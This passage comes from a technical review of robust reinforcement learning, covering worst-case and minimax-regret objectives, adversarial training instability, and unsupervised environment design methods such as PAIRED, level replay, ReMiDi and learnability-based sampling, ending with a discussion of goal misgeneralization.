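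A regularized MDP adds a penalty or bonus to the ordinary objective, as SAC does with its bonus for randomness. Zouitine and colleagues credit Derman and coauthors, and Eysenbach and Levine, with showing that a policy trained this way in one MDP is also robust to a set of MDPs around it. They also describe a result by Kumar and coauthors that the worst model differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix. For L1 balls inside the simplex, this is because the adversary always moves probability from the globally best state to the globally worst, and only the amount can vary with the current state and action.

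Other sets have a dual form, in which a search over one number replaces the search over distributions. For the relative-entropy form of the KL set with radius ρ, the lowest expected value is

max over β > 0 of −(1/β) · (ln E[exp(−βv)] + ρ),

where the expectation uses only the nominal model. An agent can therefore estimate it from ordinary samples, but one next state isn't enough. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the term with the logarithm is worth 3.80. From a single sample, the same term is just that sample's value, so it averages 5 and the aversion to bad outcomes disappears. With two samples from the same state and action, it averages 4.40.

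*ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) notes that RNAC, a robust actor-critic method, and EWoK both estimate values under worst-case dynamics by drawing several next states for each state and action, which adds overhead. Sampling this way requires a generative model, which a physical robot doesn't have.

### Why two-player training is unstable

When an agent trains against a learned adversary, each improvement by one changes the problem the other faces, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the environment stays the same while the agent learns. Tanabe and colleagues point out that RARL's critic doesn't observe the adversary's choice of parameters, so its estimates go out of date whenever the adversary changes.

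They also show that alternating training can diverge in a very simple game. The agent chooses x to maximize

y² − x² + kxy,

and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player fully optimizes against the other's last choice, the agent plays x = (k/2)y and the adversary plays y = −(k/2)x. With k = 4 and y = 1 at the start, x becomes 2, y becomes −4, x becomes −8 and y becomes 16.

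Small simultaneous gradient steps, as in M2TD3, avoid this. With a step size of 0.1, each step brings the players about 11% closer to the solution. But if the objective is just xy, each simultaneous step moves them slightly further away.

Some games have no stable solution unless the agent randomizes. In the noisy action game above, the agent's best reply to ā = −1 is a = −1, and the adversary's best reply to that is ā = 1. The agent then switches to a = 1, the adversary returns to ā = −1, and the cycle repeats. Tessler and colleagues used deterministic networks for both versions of their method and found the noisy version more sensitive to its settings.

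Neural networks add a further difficulty because the return is generally neither concave in the agent's parameters nor convex in the adversary's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of RARL, along with evidence that RARL can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs.

In a robust MDP, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary moves, while RARL treats their moves as simultaneous. These two problems differ when the game has no equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) therefore models training as a game with a leader and a follower.

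Training also fails when the adversary is too strong. In a pole-balancing task, for example, if the adversary can knock the pole over whatever the agent does, every policy has about the same worst-case return, so the agent gets no signal about how to improve. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, earlier adversarial methods assumed that a designer had already tuned the uncertainty set to avoid this.

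### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods drop the worst-case objective during training. Li and colleagues' AdaRL is a form of domain randomization that trains SAC on dynamics sampled from a Wasserstein ball around a central model. It also limits the rank of the network's weight matrices, because a network can overfit to the sampled dynamics if the rank is too high and can't represent a good policy if it is too low.

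To choose the rank, AdaRL regularly computes the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each independent direction. AdaRL keeps as many of the largest values as it can without their sum exceeding 98% of the total. If the singular values were 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, it would keep two.

AdaRL got higher returns than RNAC on all four MuJoCo robots, for example 2,110 against 1,542 on the hopper and 5,429 against 2,351 on a humanoid. But Li and colleagues measured these returns under the nominal dynamics, where a worst-case method is expected to have somewhat lower returns. The main comparison therefore can't show which method does better in the worst case. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also uses "robust" for a method that maximizes expected return over different dynamics.

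In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) leave training unchanged and make the agent more cautious when it acts. Their agent has already learned a policy, a value function and several models of the dynamics. Before each action, it simulates possible plans. After each simulated step, the algorithm shifts the predicted state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most lowers the learned value. The agent then chooses the plan that does best under these shifts.

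The models are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the simulation stops when their predictions differ too much. Without this rule, the method did worse than the original policy on a simulated robot arm. With it, the agent lost less return than the original policy when Herremans and colleagues changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, or the hopper's mass and friction. Planning without shifts gave a substantial part of the improvement for the arm, whereas most of the hopper's improvement came from the shifts. Radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well for the hopper, but performance declined at 0.12.

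The agent never learned a robust value function, so the shifts lower the *nominal* value, which assumes no further disturbances. With one simulated step, the method corresponds to a single robust Bellman update of the nominal values. Longer simulations have no such interpretation, but they improved the results for the hopper. A designer can choose or change the radius after training, but the agent has to plan before every action.

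Penalty methods have a similar tuning problem, since the designer must choose a weight for the penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat this weight as the multiplier in a constrained problem. The agent maximizes its ordinary return J(π) while keeping its worst-case return J_wc(π) above a limit d:

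max over π of min over μ ≥ 0 of J(π) + μ · (J_wc(π) − d).

A penalty with a fixed weight is the special case in which μ never changes. Andam and colleagues instead raise μ when the policy violates the constraint and lower μ when the policy satisfies it. The designer then chooses a minimum return, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

Their adversary alters what the agent observes and leaves the dynamics unchanged, so the results don't directly apply to uncertain friction or mass. The algorithm also has to replace J_wc with an estimate. One of their bounds limits the loss from an attack to 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the agent's normal and attacked action probabilities, where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 20,000, but two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is only informative if the average distance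 is below 0.01. It can still indicate how to change the policy, but it usually can't certify that the worst-case return stays above d.

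## Minimax regret

The worst-case rule makes the yard robot wait because of the locked-gate environment, where no policy earns more than 1. Minimax regret avoids this by subtracting B(θ), the best return any policy achieves in environment θ, from every policy's return there before applying the worst-case rule. The two rules therefore choose the same policy if B(θ) is the same in every environment.

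In online reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the total loss over all the episodes in which an agent learns. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish this cumulative regret from the regret of a fixed policy over one episode, which minimax regret limits. If the yard robot uses Careful for 100 trips on normal ground, its cumulative regret is 300. A learner that recognizes the ground on the first trip and then switches to Fast has a cumulative regret of 3.

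### The case for regret

A policy's regret in an environment can't exceed the difference between the best and worst returns there. In the hopeless yard, returns range only from 0 to 1, so regret there is at most 1, less than the 3 points that Careful loses on normal ground or the 6 that Fast loses on slippery ground. Regret can still be large when the best return is low. If Fast wrecked the robot at the locked gate and earned −100, its regret there would be 101.

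Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Suppose the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of returns among successes and the range among failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax regret policy does too. In the yard, successful deliveries earn between 6 and 10, and failures earn 0 or 1. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 6 − 1 = 5. Careful succeeds wherever success is possible, so its regret can't exceed the larger of the two ranges, which is 4.

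Minimax regret also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each environment occurs. A policy's average regret can't exceed its largest regret, which is 3 for Careful, so no other policy's average return can be more than 3 points above Careful's. With the probabilities in the running example, Fast's average return is 2.22 points above Careful's.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply this argument to the mouse that learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum therefore loses at most ε on average, even if mazes with cheese outside the corner become common after training. The guarantee covers only mazes in the original set.

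### Mixing two policies

The robot can reduce its largest regret further by choosing a policy at random before each trip. If it uses Fast with probability q and Careful otherwise, its expected regret is 3(1 − q) on normal ground, 6q on slippery ground and 1 in the hopeless yard. At q = 1/3 the first two are both 2, so the largest regret falls from 3 to 2.

No other mixture does better. If the adversary chooses normal ground with probability 2/3 and slippery ground with probability 1/3, Fast and Careful both have an expected regret of 2, and Wait's is higher.

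This number doesn't show that the mixture makes the robot fail on a third of its trips over slippery ground, where Careful never fails. The theorem about success and failure doesn't rule this out, because it requires every return to count as a success or a failure, and the mixture's expected return of 4 on slippery ground is neither.

### Chernoff's objection

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks two existing ones. Suppose the robot gains a fourth policy, Sprint, which earns 14 on normal ground, −5 on slippery ground and 0 in the hopeless yard. The best return on normal ground rises from 10 to 14, so the regret of every older policy there rises by 4.

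| Regret | Normal | Slippery | Hopeless | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Wait | 13 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Sprint | 0 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

The rule now selects Fast instead of Careful, although neither policy has changed and the robot never uses Sprint.

Randomizing changes the example but doesn't remove the objection. The best mixture assigns probability 7/18 to Sprint and 11/18 to Careful, so Sprint is no longer irrelevant. But if Sprint earned −20 on slippery ground, the best mixture would exclude Sprint, and its availability would still raise the probability of Fast from 1/3 to 7/9.

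One reply is that regret measures avoidable loss, and Sprint makes a larger loss avoidable. The states and actions of an MDP also determine which policies are available, so a designer can't add policies arbitrarily. This reply is only partly convincing, because fitting a faster motor could still change how the robot ought to behave, even if it never uses the extra speed.

A stronger reply is that the worst-case rule has a similar weakness. Giving every policy the same bonus of 10 in the hopeless yard would switch the worst-case choice from Wait to Careful, but it would not change any regrets. The average-case rule has neither weakness, but it needs probabilities.

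### Rewards on different scales

Minimax regret can depend mostly on the environments with large rewards. If parcels delivered on normal ground were worth ten times as much, the returns there would be 100 for Fast, 70 for Careful and 10 for Wait. Careful's largest regret would be 30 and Fast's would still be 6, so the rule would choose Fast, even though it never delivers anything on slippery ground.

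This is a reasonable choice if the returns measure the same thing everywhere, such as money, since losing 30 is worse than losing 6. Otherwise, as with video games that award points differently, the designer has to rescale the returns.

Dividing each regret by the best return in that environment can undo the main advantage of minimax regret. With the original returns, the largest relative regret is 1 for Fast, 1 for Careful and 0.9 for Wait. The hopeless yard now counts as much as the others, and the robot waits again. A better solution here is to give a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. Careful then has no regret in any environment, although the reward no longer distinguishes fast deliveries from slow ones.

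### Regret that no agent can remove

B(θ) is the return of a policy chosen with knowledge of θ, and the agent may not have that knowledge. In the earlier example where p is either 0 or 1, the best possible return is 4.74, but no agent can guarantee more than 4.29, which leaves a regret of 0.45.

Because of such regret, the rule can fail to penalize losses that the agent could avoid. Suppose the robot may be sent either to the yard or to a corridor with two doors. One door leads to a return of 20 and the other to 0, and the robot can't tell which is which. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 10, and no policy can guarantee less. In the yard, even Wait has a regret of at most 9. Fast, Careful and Wait therefore all have the same largest regret overall, and the rule ranks them equally.

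Restricting the comparison to policies that can't observe θ doesn't help. "Always go left" is such a policy, and it earns 20 whenever the left door is correct. There are three better replies:

- The designer can break ties by minimizing regret in the remaining environments, which restores the choice between yard policies.
- The designer can compare the agent with a policy it could actually use, as Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow did in 2016 with a safe baseline. If the baseline tosses a coin in the corridor, an agent that does the same has no regret there. However, the result then depends on the baseline.
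- The designer can keep the definition and accept a weaker guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that their bound still holds for agents that can't observe θ if it includes the smallest regret that a fixed policy can achieve.

### Uncertain rewards

When the transition probabilities are known and the designer has a finite list of possible reward functions, minimax regret is easy to compute. The designer first solves one MDP per reward function to find the best return under each, then uses a linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A linear program works because the return is a linear function of how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. This policy may have to randomize, as in the yard example.

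The problem is harder if each reward can lie anywhere in an interval. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the rewards, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, where every reward is at one end of its interval. But 20 uncertain rewards give 2²⁰ corners, or about a million. In 2009, Xu and Mannor proved that minimizing the largest regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard in general.

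### Why the robust Bellman equation does not carry over

With uncertain transitions, the largest regret may not be at a corner at all. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an attempt fails with an unknown probability x between 0 and 1. After a failure, the agent can try again or give up. At γ = 1/2, trying again is never worse, and the regret of a policy that gives up is

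x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

This policy has its lowest return at x = 1, but it has no regret there because no policy can succeed. It also has no regret at x = 0, because no attempt fails. Its regret peaks at 0.072 when x is about 0.54. The worst model for return is therefore not the worst model for regret, even though the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, since only one transition is uncertain.

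The difficulty is that the adversary tries to lower the agent's return while keeping the best policy's return high, and both returns depend on the same transition probabilities. The worst choice in one state can therefore depend on the choices in other states, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

Under a single known model, regret does satisfy a recursive equation. Rigter and colleagues derived it for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. For discounted returns, it becomes

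regret(s) = Σ π(a | s) · (gap(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · regret(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions and gap(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. It seems natural to let an adversary pick the worst model at every step, as in the robust Bellman equation. Rigter and colleagues first claimed that this gives the exact answer for state-action rectangular sets, but a correction in Rigter's thesis withdraws the claim.

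A small example shows the error. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel now for a return of 5 or open one of two boxes in a shed. Each box is worth either 0 or 10, independently of the other, and there is no discounting. A policy that enters the shed and opens box A has a true maximum regret of 10, which occurs when A is worth 0 and B is worth 10.

The recursion gives 15. It adds 5 for entering the shed, assuming both boxes are worth 0, and then 10 for opening the wrong box, assuming B is worth 10. The gap at the first step depends on what the boxes are worth, but in the recursion the adversary can change those values before the second step. The recursion can therefore overestimate the largest regret, though it never underestimates it.

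There is probably no efficient way to correct this. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard, even for state-action rectangular sets. This means it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Ghavamzadeh and coauthors stated this result in 2016, but their proof covered only a restricted class of policies. Finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is also hard, whereas robust value iteration finds the best worst-case return for the same kind of set.

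### Planning with a list of models

Most algorithms replace the uncertainty set with a finite sample of complete models. This preserves the links between states, but the result doesn't cover models outside the sample.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that the problem is still NP-hard for policies that assign one fixed action to each state. They start from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and turn each clause into an MDP. The agent visits the variables in order and sets each one to true or false. It gets a return of 1 if any of its choices satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. (With discounting, later rewards have to be larger to keep this return at 1.) Each clause can be satisfied on its own, so the best return in every MDP is 1. A policy therefore has zero regret in all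 the MDPs exactly when its choices satisfy the whole formula.

In 2013, Ahmed and coauthors formulated the search for such a policy as a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable for each state and action that is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. Because this program is slow to solve for large problems, they also proposed an approximation called cumulative expected myopic regret, which compares the immediate cost of an action with the lowest immediate cost available in that state. An action with the lowest immediate cost therefore adds no regret, even if it leads to a dead end.

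Rigter and colleagues instead make the adversary keep the same model for n steps at a time. The agent chooses an option, here a policy for those n steps, and dynamic programming connects the options. In the shed example, n = 2 is enough to reduce the computed regret from 15 to the correct 10. Doubling n never worsens the best bound the method can find, but the program that computes each option can grow exponentially with n.

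Rigter and colleagues tested the method on a medical treatment problem, a grid with uncertain obstacles, and an underwater glider with 12 models of the ocean currents, one for each hour of the day's forecast. Longer options gave lower regret on the glider and grid tasks, and with large enough n the method outperformed the mixed-integer program. They attribute this to the options' limited memory, which lets actions depend on the number of steps taken.

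Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, builds a policy by gradually fixing the actions in more states. For each partial policy, it finds the best completion for each model separately. A single completion has to use the same actions in all the models, so it can't do better in any model than the completion chosen for that model. If the maximum regret of these separate completions is still higher than that of the best complete policy found so far, KAPS discards the partial policy and all its completions.

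The table shows the largest regret that each method achieved on three tasks within five minutes.

| Method | Disaster rescue, 32 states, 12 models | Disaster rescue, 100 states, 20 models | Taxi, 501 states, 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the average of the models | 0.58 | 3.33 | 35.4 |
| Best of the models' own optimal policies | 0.49 | 1.58 | 21.3 |
| Myopic regret, three-step options | 0.87 | 3.56 | 21.3 |
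| Rigter and colleagues, three-step options | 0.57 | 1.18 | 38.9 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.56 | 9.28 | 21.3 |
| KAPS | 0.34 | 1.06 | 12.5 |

KAPS proved that its first and third results were optimal. The mixed-integer program is also exact given enough time, but it timed out on all three tasks. KAPS had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in 11 of 13 tests, and its regret was 0.01 above the lowest in the other two. The comparison probably understates what options can do, because Lutz and colleagues allowed only policies that ignore the time step, which removes the memory Rigter and colleagues considered crucial.

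### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the environment becomes known shortly before a run, but the designer can prepare only a few policies, for instance because each one needs approval. If the yard robot could store two policies and choose between them once it knew the environment, storing Fast and Careful would reduce its largest regret from 3 to 1.

KAPS can also optimize such a set of policies. In all six types of task that Lutz and colleagues tested, the second policy reduced regret the most, and in two of them it eliminated regret.

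Engelen and colleagues also studied robots that must identify the environment by trial and error. In a simulated data center, their agent used a bandit algorithm to choose among ten prepared cooling policies. After 10,000 trials of 100 steps each, it identified the best policy in only about half of the tests, but the policies it recommended were nearly as good as the best one.

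## Training on environments chosen for high regret

The planning methods in the previous section solve a separate MDP for every model on a short list. A deep RL agent may face billions of possible mazes, so its designer can't list them or compute the best return in each. Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design for this situation. The designer specifies which features can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm keeps choosing new settings while the agent learns. Researchers call each setting θ a level.

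### A game over levels

Training becomes a game between the agent and an adversary that picks the levels. Domain randomization is the special case in which the adversary gets the same reward for every level and draws them at random. When the levels are mazes, an adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return tends to build mazes with no path to the goal. Such mazes have zero regret because no policy does better in them than the agent, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by building them.

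The agent can train on its ordinary return. The best possible return in a level doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so any increase in the agent's return on the chosen levels lowers its regret by the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum.

Let G(π, Λ) be the expected regret of policy π when the adversary draws levels from the distribution Λ. Suppose π* and Λ* form an equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Then for every policy π,

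max over Λ of G(π*, Λ) = G(π*, Λ*) ≤ G(π, Λ*) ≤ max over Λ of G(π, Λ).

The equality holds because the adversary can't increase regret by switching strategies, and the first inequality holds because the agent can't reduce regret by switching policies. Therefore, no policy has a smaller maximum regret than π*.

In the yard example, a robot that always uses Careful has its largest regret on normal ground, so the adversary picks normal ground every time. The robot then learns Fast, and the adversary switches to slippery ground, where Fast has a regret of 6. The equilibrium is the mixture of Fast and Careful from the previous section. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium, and the robot and the adversary may keep switching in response to each other.

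### PAIRED: estimating the best return with a second agent

The adversary needs an estimate of regret, which requires an estimate of the best return. The method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, PAIRED, gets one by training a second agent. A generator network builds each level, and both the main agent (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) attempt it several times. The estimated regret is

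highest return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist.

The generator and the antagonist both receive this regret estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If a maze is impossible, both agents get no reward, so the generator gets none either. If the agents also receive more reward for finishing quickly, the generator gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

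The estimate is too low when neither agent has found the best policy. If both had learned only Careful, the estimated regret on normal ground would be 0 instead of 3. The equilibrium guarantee therefore requires the generator and the antagonist to be jointly optimal against the protagonist. Without this condition, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

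Dennis and colleagues trained agents in small grid mazes, where the agents could see only their immediate surroundings, then tested them in hand-designed mazes. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per maze.

| Solved attempts | PAIRED | Adversary that lowers return | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Later methods quickly overtook these first results for the approach. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that agents trained on selected random mazes did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. In a car-racing game, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, which led the protagonist to learn policies that performed badly even on simple tracks. The tracks also gradually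 became less complex.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay has no generator to train. In its robust version, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability, draw a random level and run the agent on it without training.
2. Otherwise, draw a level from a store of earlier ones and train the agent on it.
3. Estimate the agent's regret in that level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in the store.

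Step 2 is more likely to draw levels with high estimated regret. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that it also favours levels with old estimates, because the agent's policy has changed since those estimates were made.

The original version also trained the agent on the random levels from step 1. Jiang and colleagues proved that this weakens the guarantee. If a share 1 − p of training uses random levels, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, this bound is 1, which any agent would satisfy. If the agent trains only on stored levels, the bound is 0.

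In the car-racing game, the robust version trained on half as many runs as the original but scored significantly higher on copies of 20 Formula One tracks.

Without an antagonist, the algorithm has to estimate regret from the agent's own runs. The two usual estimates are

positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0),

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(sₜ)),

where the sums run over the T steps of a run. V(sₜ) is the return that the agent's value network predicts from step t, and Aₜ is the amount by which the run turned out better than predicted. R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level.

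ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds new levels by editing stored ones. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes small random changes to it, such as moving a wall, and estimates the agent's regret on the result in the same way as level replay. If the estimate is high enough, ACCEL stores the edited level. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) points out that this assumes regret changes gradually as the level changes. When that holds, ACCEL can build complex levels through many small edits, even ones that a random draw would almost never produce.

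### When the estimates are wrong

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked these estimates on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range-finder. They collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss varied so much that many levels the robot had already mastered got high scores. The robot therefore spent much of its training on levels from which it could learn little.

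Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value predictions are the cause. The table illustrates this for levels with a single decision, where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last two columns show alternatives described below.

| Level | Success rate | Predicted return | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, but looks harder | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
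| Half mastered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hard, but looks easy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Solvable, but never solved | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Positive value loss and MaxMC both rank the mastered level above the hard one, where the agent's regret is 0.9. None of the four scores can distinguish an impossible level from a solvable one that the agent has never solved.

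Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by learnability instead, which they define as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, runs the agent on thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest learnability. By default, it then trains the agent for 50 updates on an equal mix of stored and new random levels before refilling the store.

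In three of the four test domains, Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on the levels where it did worst. Their method did better than domain randomization and level replay in all three, and better than ACCEL in the two where they included it. In the fourth domain, where several robots navigate together, it beat all three methods on hand-designed and random maps. In the single-robot navigation task, they also selected levels by exact failure rate, 1 − p, and drew only solvable ones, so that the score corresponded closely to true regret. This did about as well as selecting by learnability, so regret itself was not the problem. When they allowed impossible levels, the same score did poorly because it selected the impossible ones.

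This form of learnability applies only to tasks with two outcomes, and estimating p takes many extra runs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this measure to choose levels in open-ended worlds.

Sampling for Learnability and level replay work less well when the levels that matter are rare. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) added a key and a locked door to the standard grid mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only path. Sampling for Learnability did poorly on test mazes that required the key, and level replay with either of the usual regret estimates did very poorly.

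Their alternative, maximized negative advantage (MNA), is high when runs go worse than predicted. Suppose that at some step of a run, the rewards so far plus the predicted future return add up to 0.9. If the environment is deterministic and the prediction is right, an agent could repeat those steps and then follow its current policy for an expected return of 0.9. The highest such total along the run is therefore a lower bound on the best return. MNA subtracts the run's actual return from this bound and averages the result over different starting points and horizons. The values in the table use a horizon that extends to the end of the run.

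If the predictions are too high, this bound fails and impossible levels can look promising. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels until the agent first solves them by chance.

With MNA, level replay beat all the existing methods on the key mazes. A new generator called DEGen did even better, especially when training mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. DEGen builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator learns which additions raised the estimated regret instead of getting one score for the whole maze. Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with level replay.

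DEGen requires knowing which parts of a level determine what the agent sees. This is easy in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game, and Mead and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could generate the observations directly. *TRACED* (2025) already uses a learned dynamics model in a smaller role. It adds the model's prediction error to positive value loss, which raises the scores of levels whose dynamics the model predicts badly.

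### When the largest regret cannot fall

Exact regret can also stop an agent from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden at the left or right end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. An agent that guesses has an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9.

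At equilibrium, the adversary therefore picks only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. The previous section described the same kind of tie between policies, but here the tie also affects the training data, because the agent gets no experience of the levels where it could still improve.

Selecting for learnability doesn't solve this problem. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25.

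Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary game.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary used, and remove those levels.
3. Find an equilibrium for the remaining levels, and repeat until none are left.

The final policy provably still has the smallest possible maximum regret over all levels. Each round keeps the agent's regret unchanged in the removed levels and never increases its largest regret in the remaining levels. The largest regret in the remaining levels may not be the lowest possible, because some of them can look the same as removed levels at first, and the agent must act as before while they do.

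Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few rounds of level replay. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide the answer. The rewards were 1 and −1 when the answer was visible and ten times as large when it was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer has an expected return of −9.7 and a regret of 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2. Ordinary level replay with exact regret therefore trained almost only on hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. An agent trained with ReMiDi guessed hidden answers just as well and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

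Another test used simulated walking robots. The adversary could disturb a robot's movements or give it a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. The table shows the average return for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Robust level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include regret that no agent could eliminate. They note that such regret has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from concentrating on levels that have it. More accurate estimates could therefore make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a situation could have arisen in the removed levels, which is easy in these tests but often impractical elsewhere.

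### A guarantee of convergence

The guarantees for PAIRED, level replay and ReMiDi all assume that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the first proof of convergence for this kind of training, although to a weaker kind of solution. Their adversary is a list of probabilities y, one for each of a finite number of levels. It receives a bonus for spreading its choices:

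min over π of max over y of Σ yᵢ G(π, θᵢ) − η Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ,

where G(π, θᵢ) is the agent's regret in level θᵢ and η sets the size of the bonus. For a fixed policy, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(G(π, θᵢ)/η). Against Careful, with η = 1, the adversary picks normal ground 84% of the time, the hopeless yard 11% and slippery ground 4%. Without the bonus, it would always pick normal ground.

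The bonus gives the adversary a single best reply that changes smoothly with the policy. The algorithm updates both the agent and the adversary by gradient steps, with much smaller steps for the agent so that the adversary stays close to its best reply. Monette and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy that small changes can barely improve. A large change might still help. The objective is also not exactly the largest regret, because it includes the bonus.

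The practical version of the algorithm differs from the one in the proof because it uses a different learning rule for the agent and usually replaces low-scoring levels during training. In standard grid mazes, where Monette and colleagues could compute exact regret, it clearly beat the other methods on the worst solvable levels. In a harder set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it selected levels for learnability. The convergence proof doesn't cover selection for learnability, because the agent and the adversary then no longer have exactly opposite objectives.

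### Rare levels and the wrong goal

The first section described a mouse that learned to go to the corner of a maze because the cheese was nearly always there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the corner a proxy goal and the cheese the true goal. They call the mouse's failure goal misgeneralization, since it navigates capably toward the wrong thing. To analyse when training can prevent this, they classify levels as follows:

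- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so training there can never penalize a mouse for seeking the corner. Most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. When C = 0, every level belongs to exactly one of these two classes.

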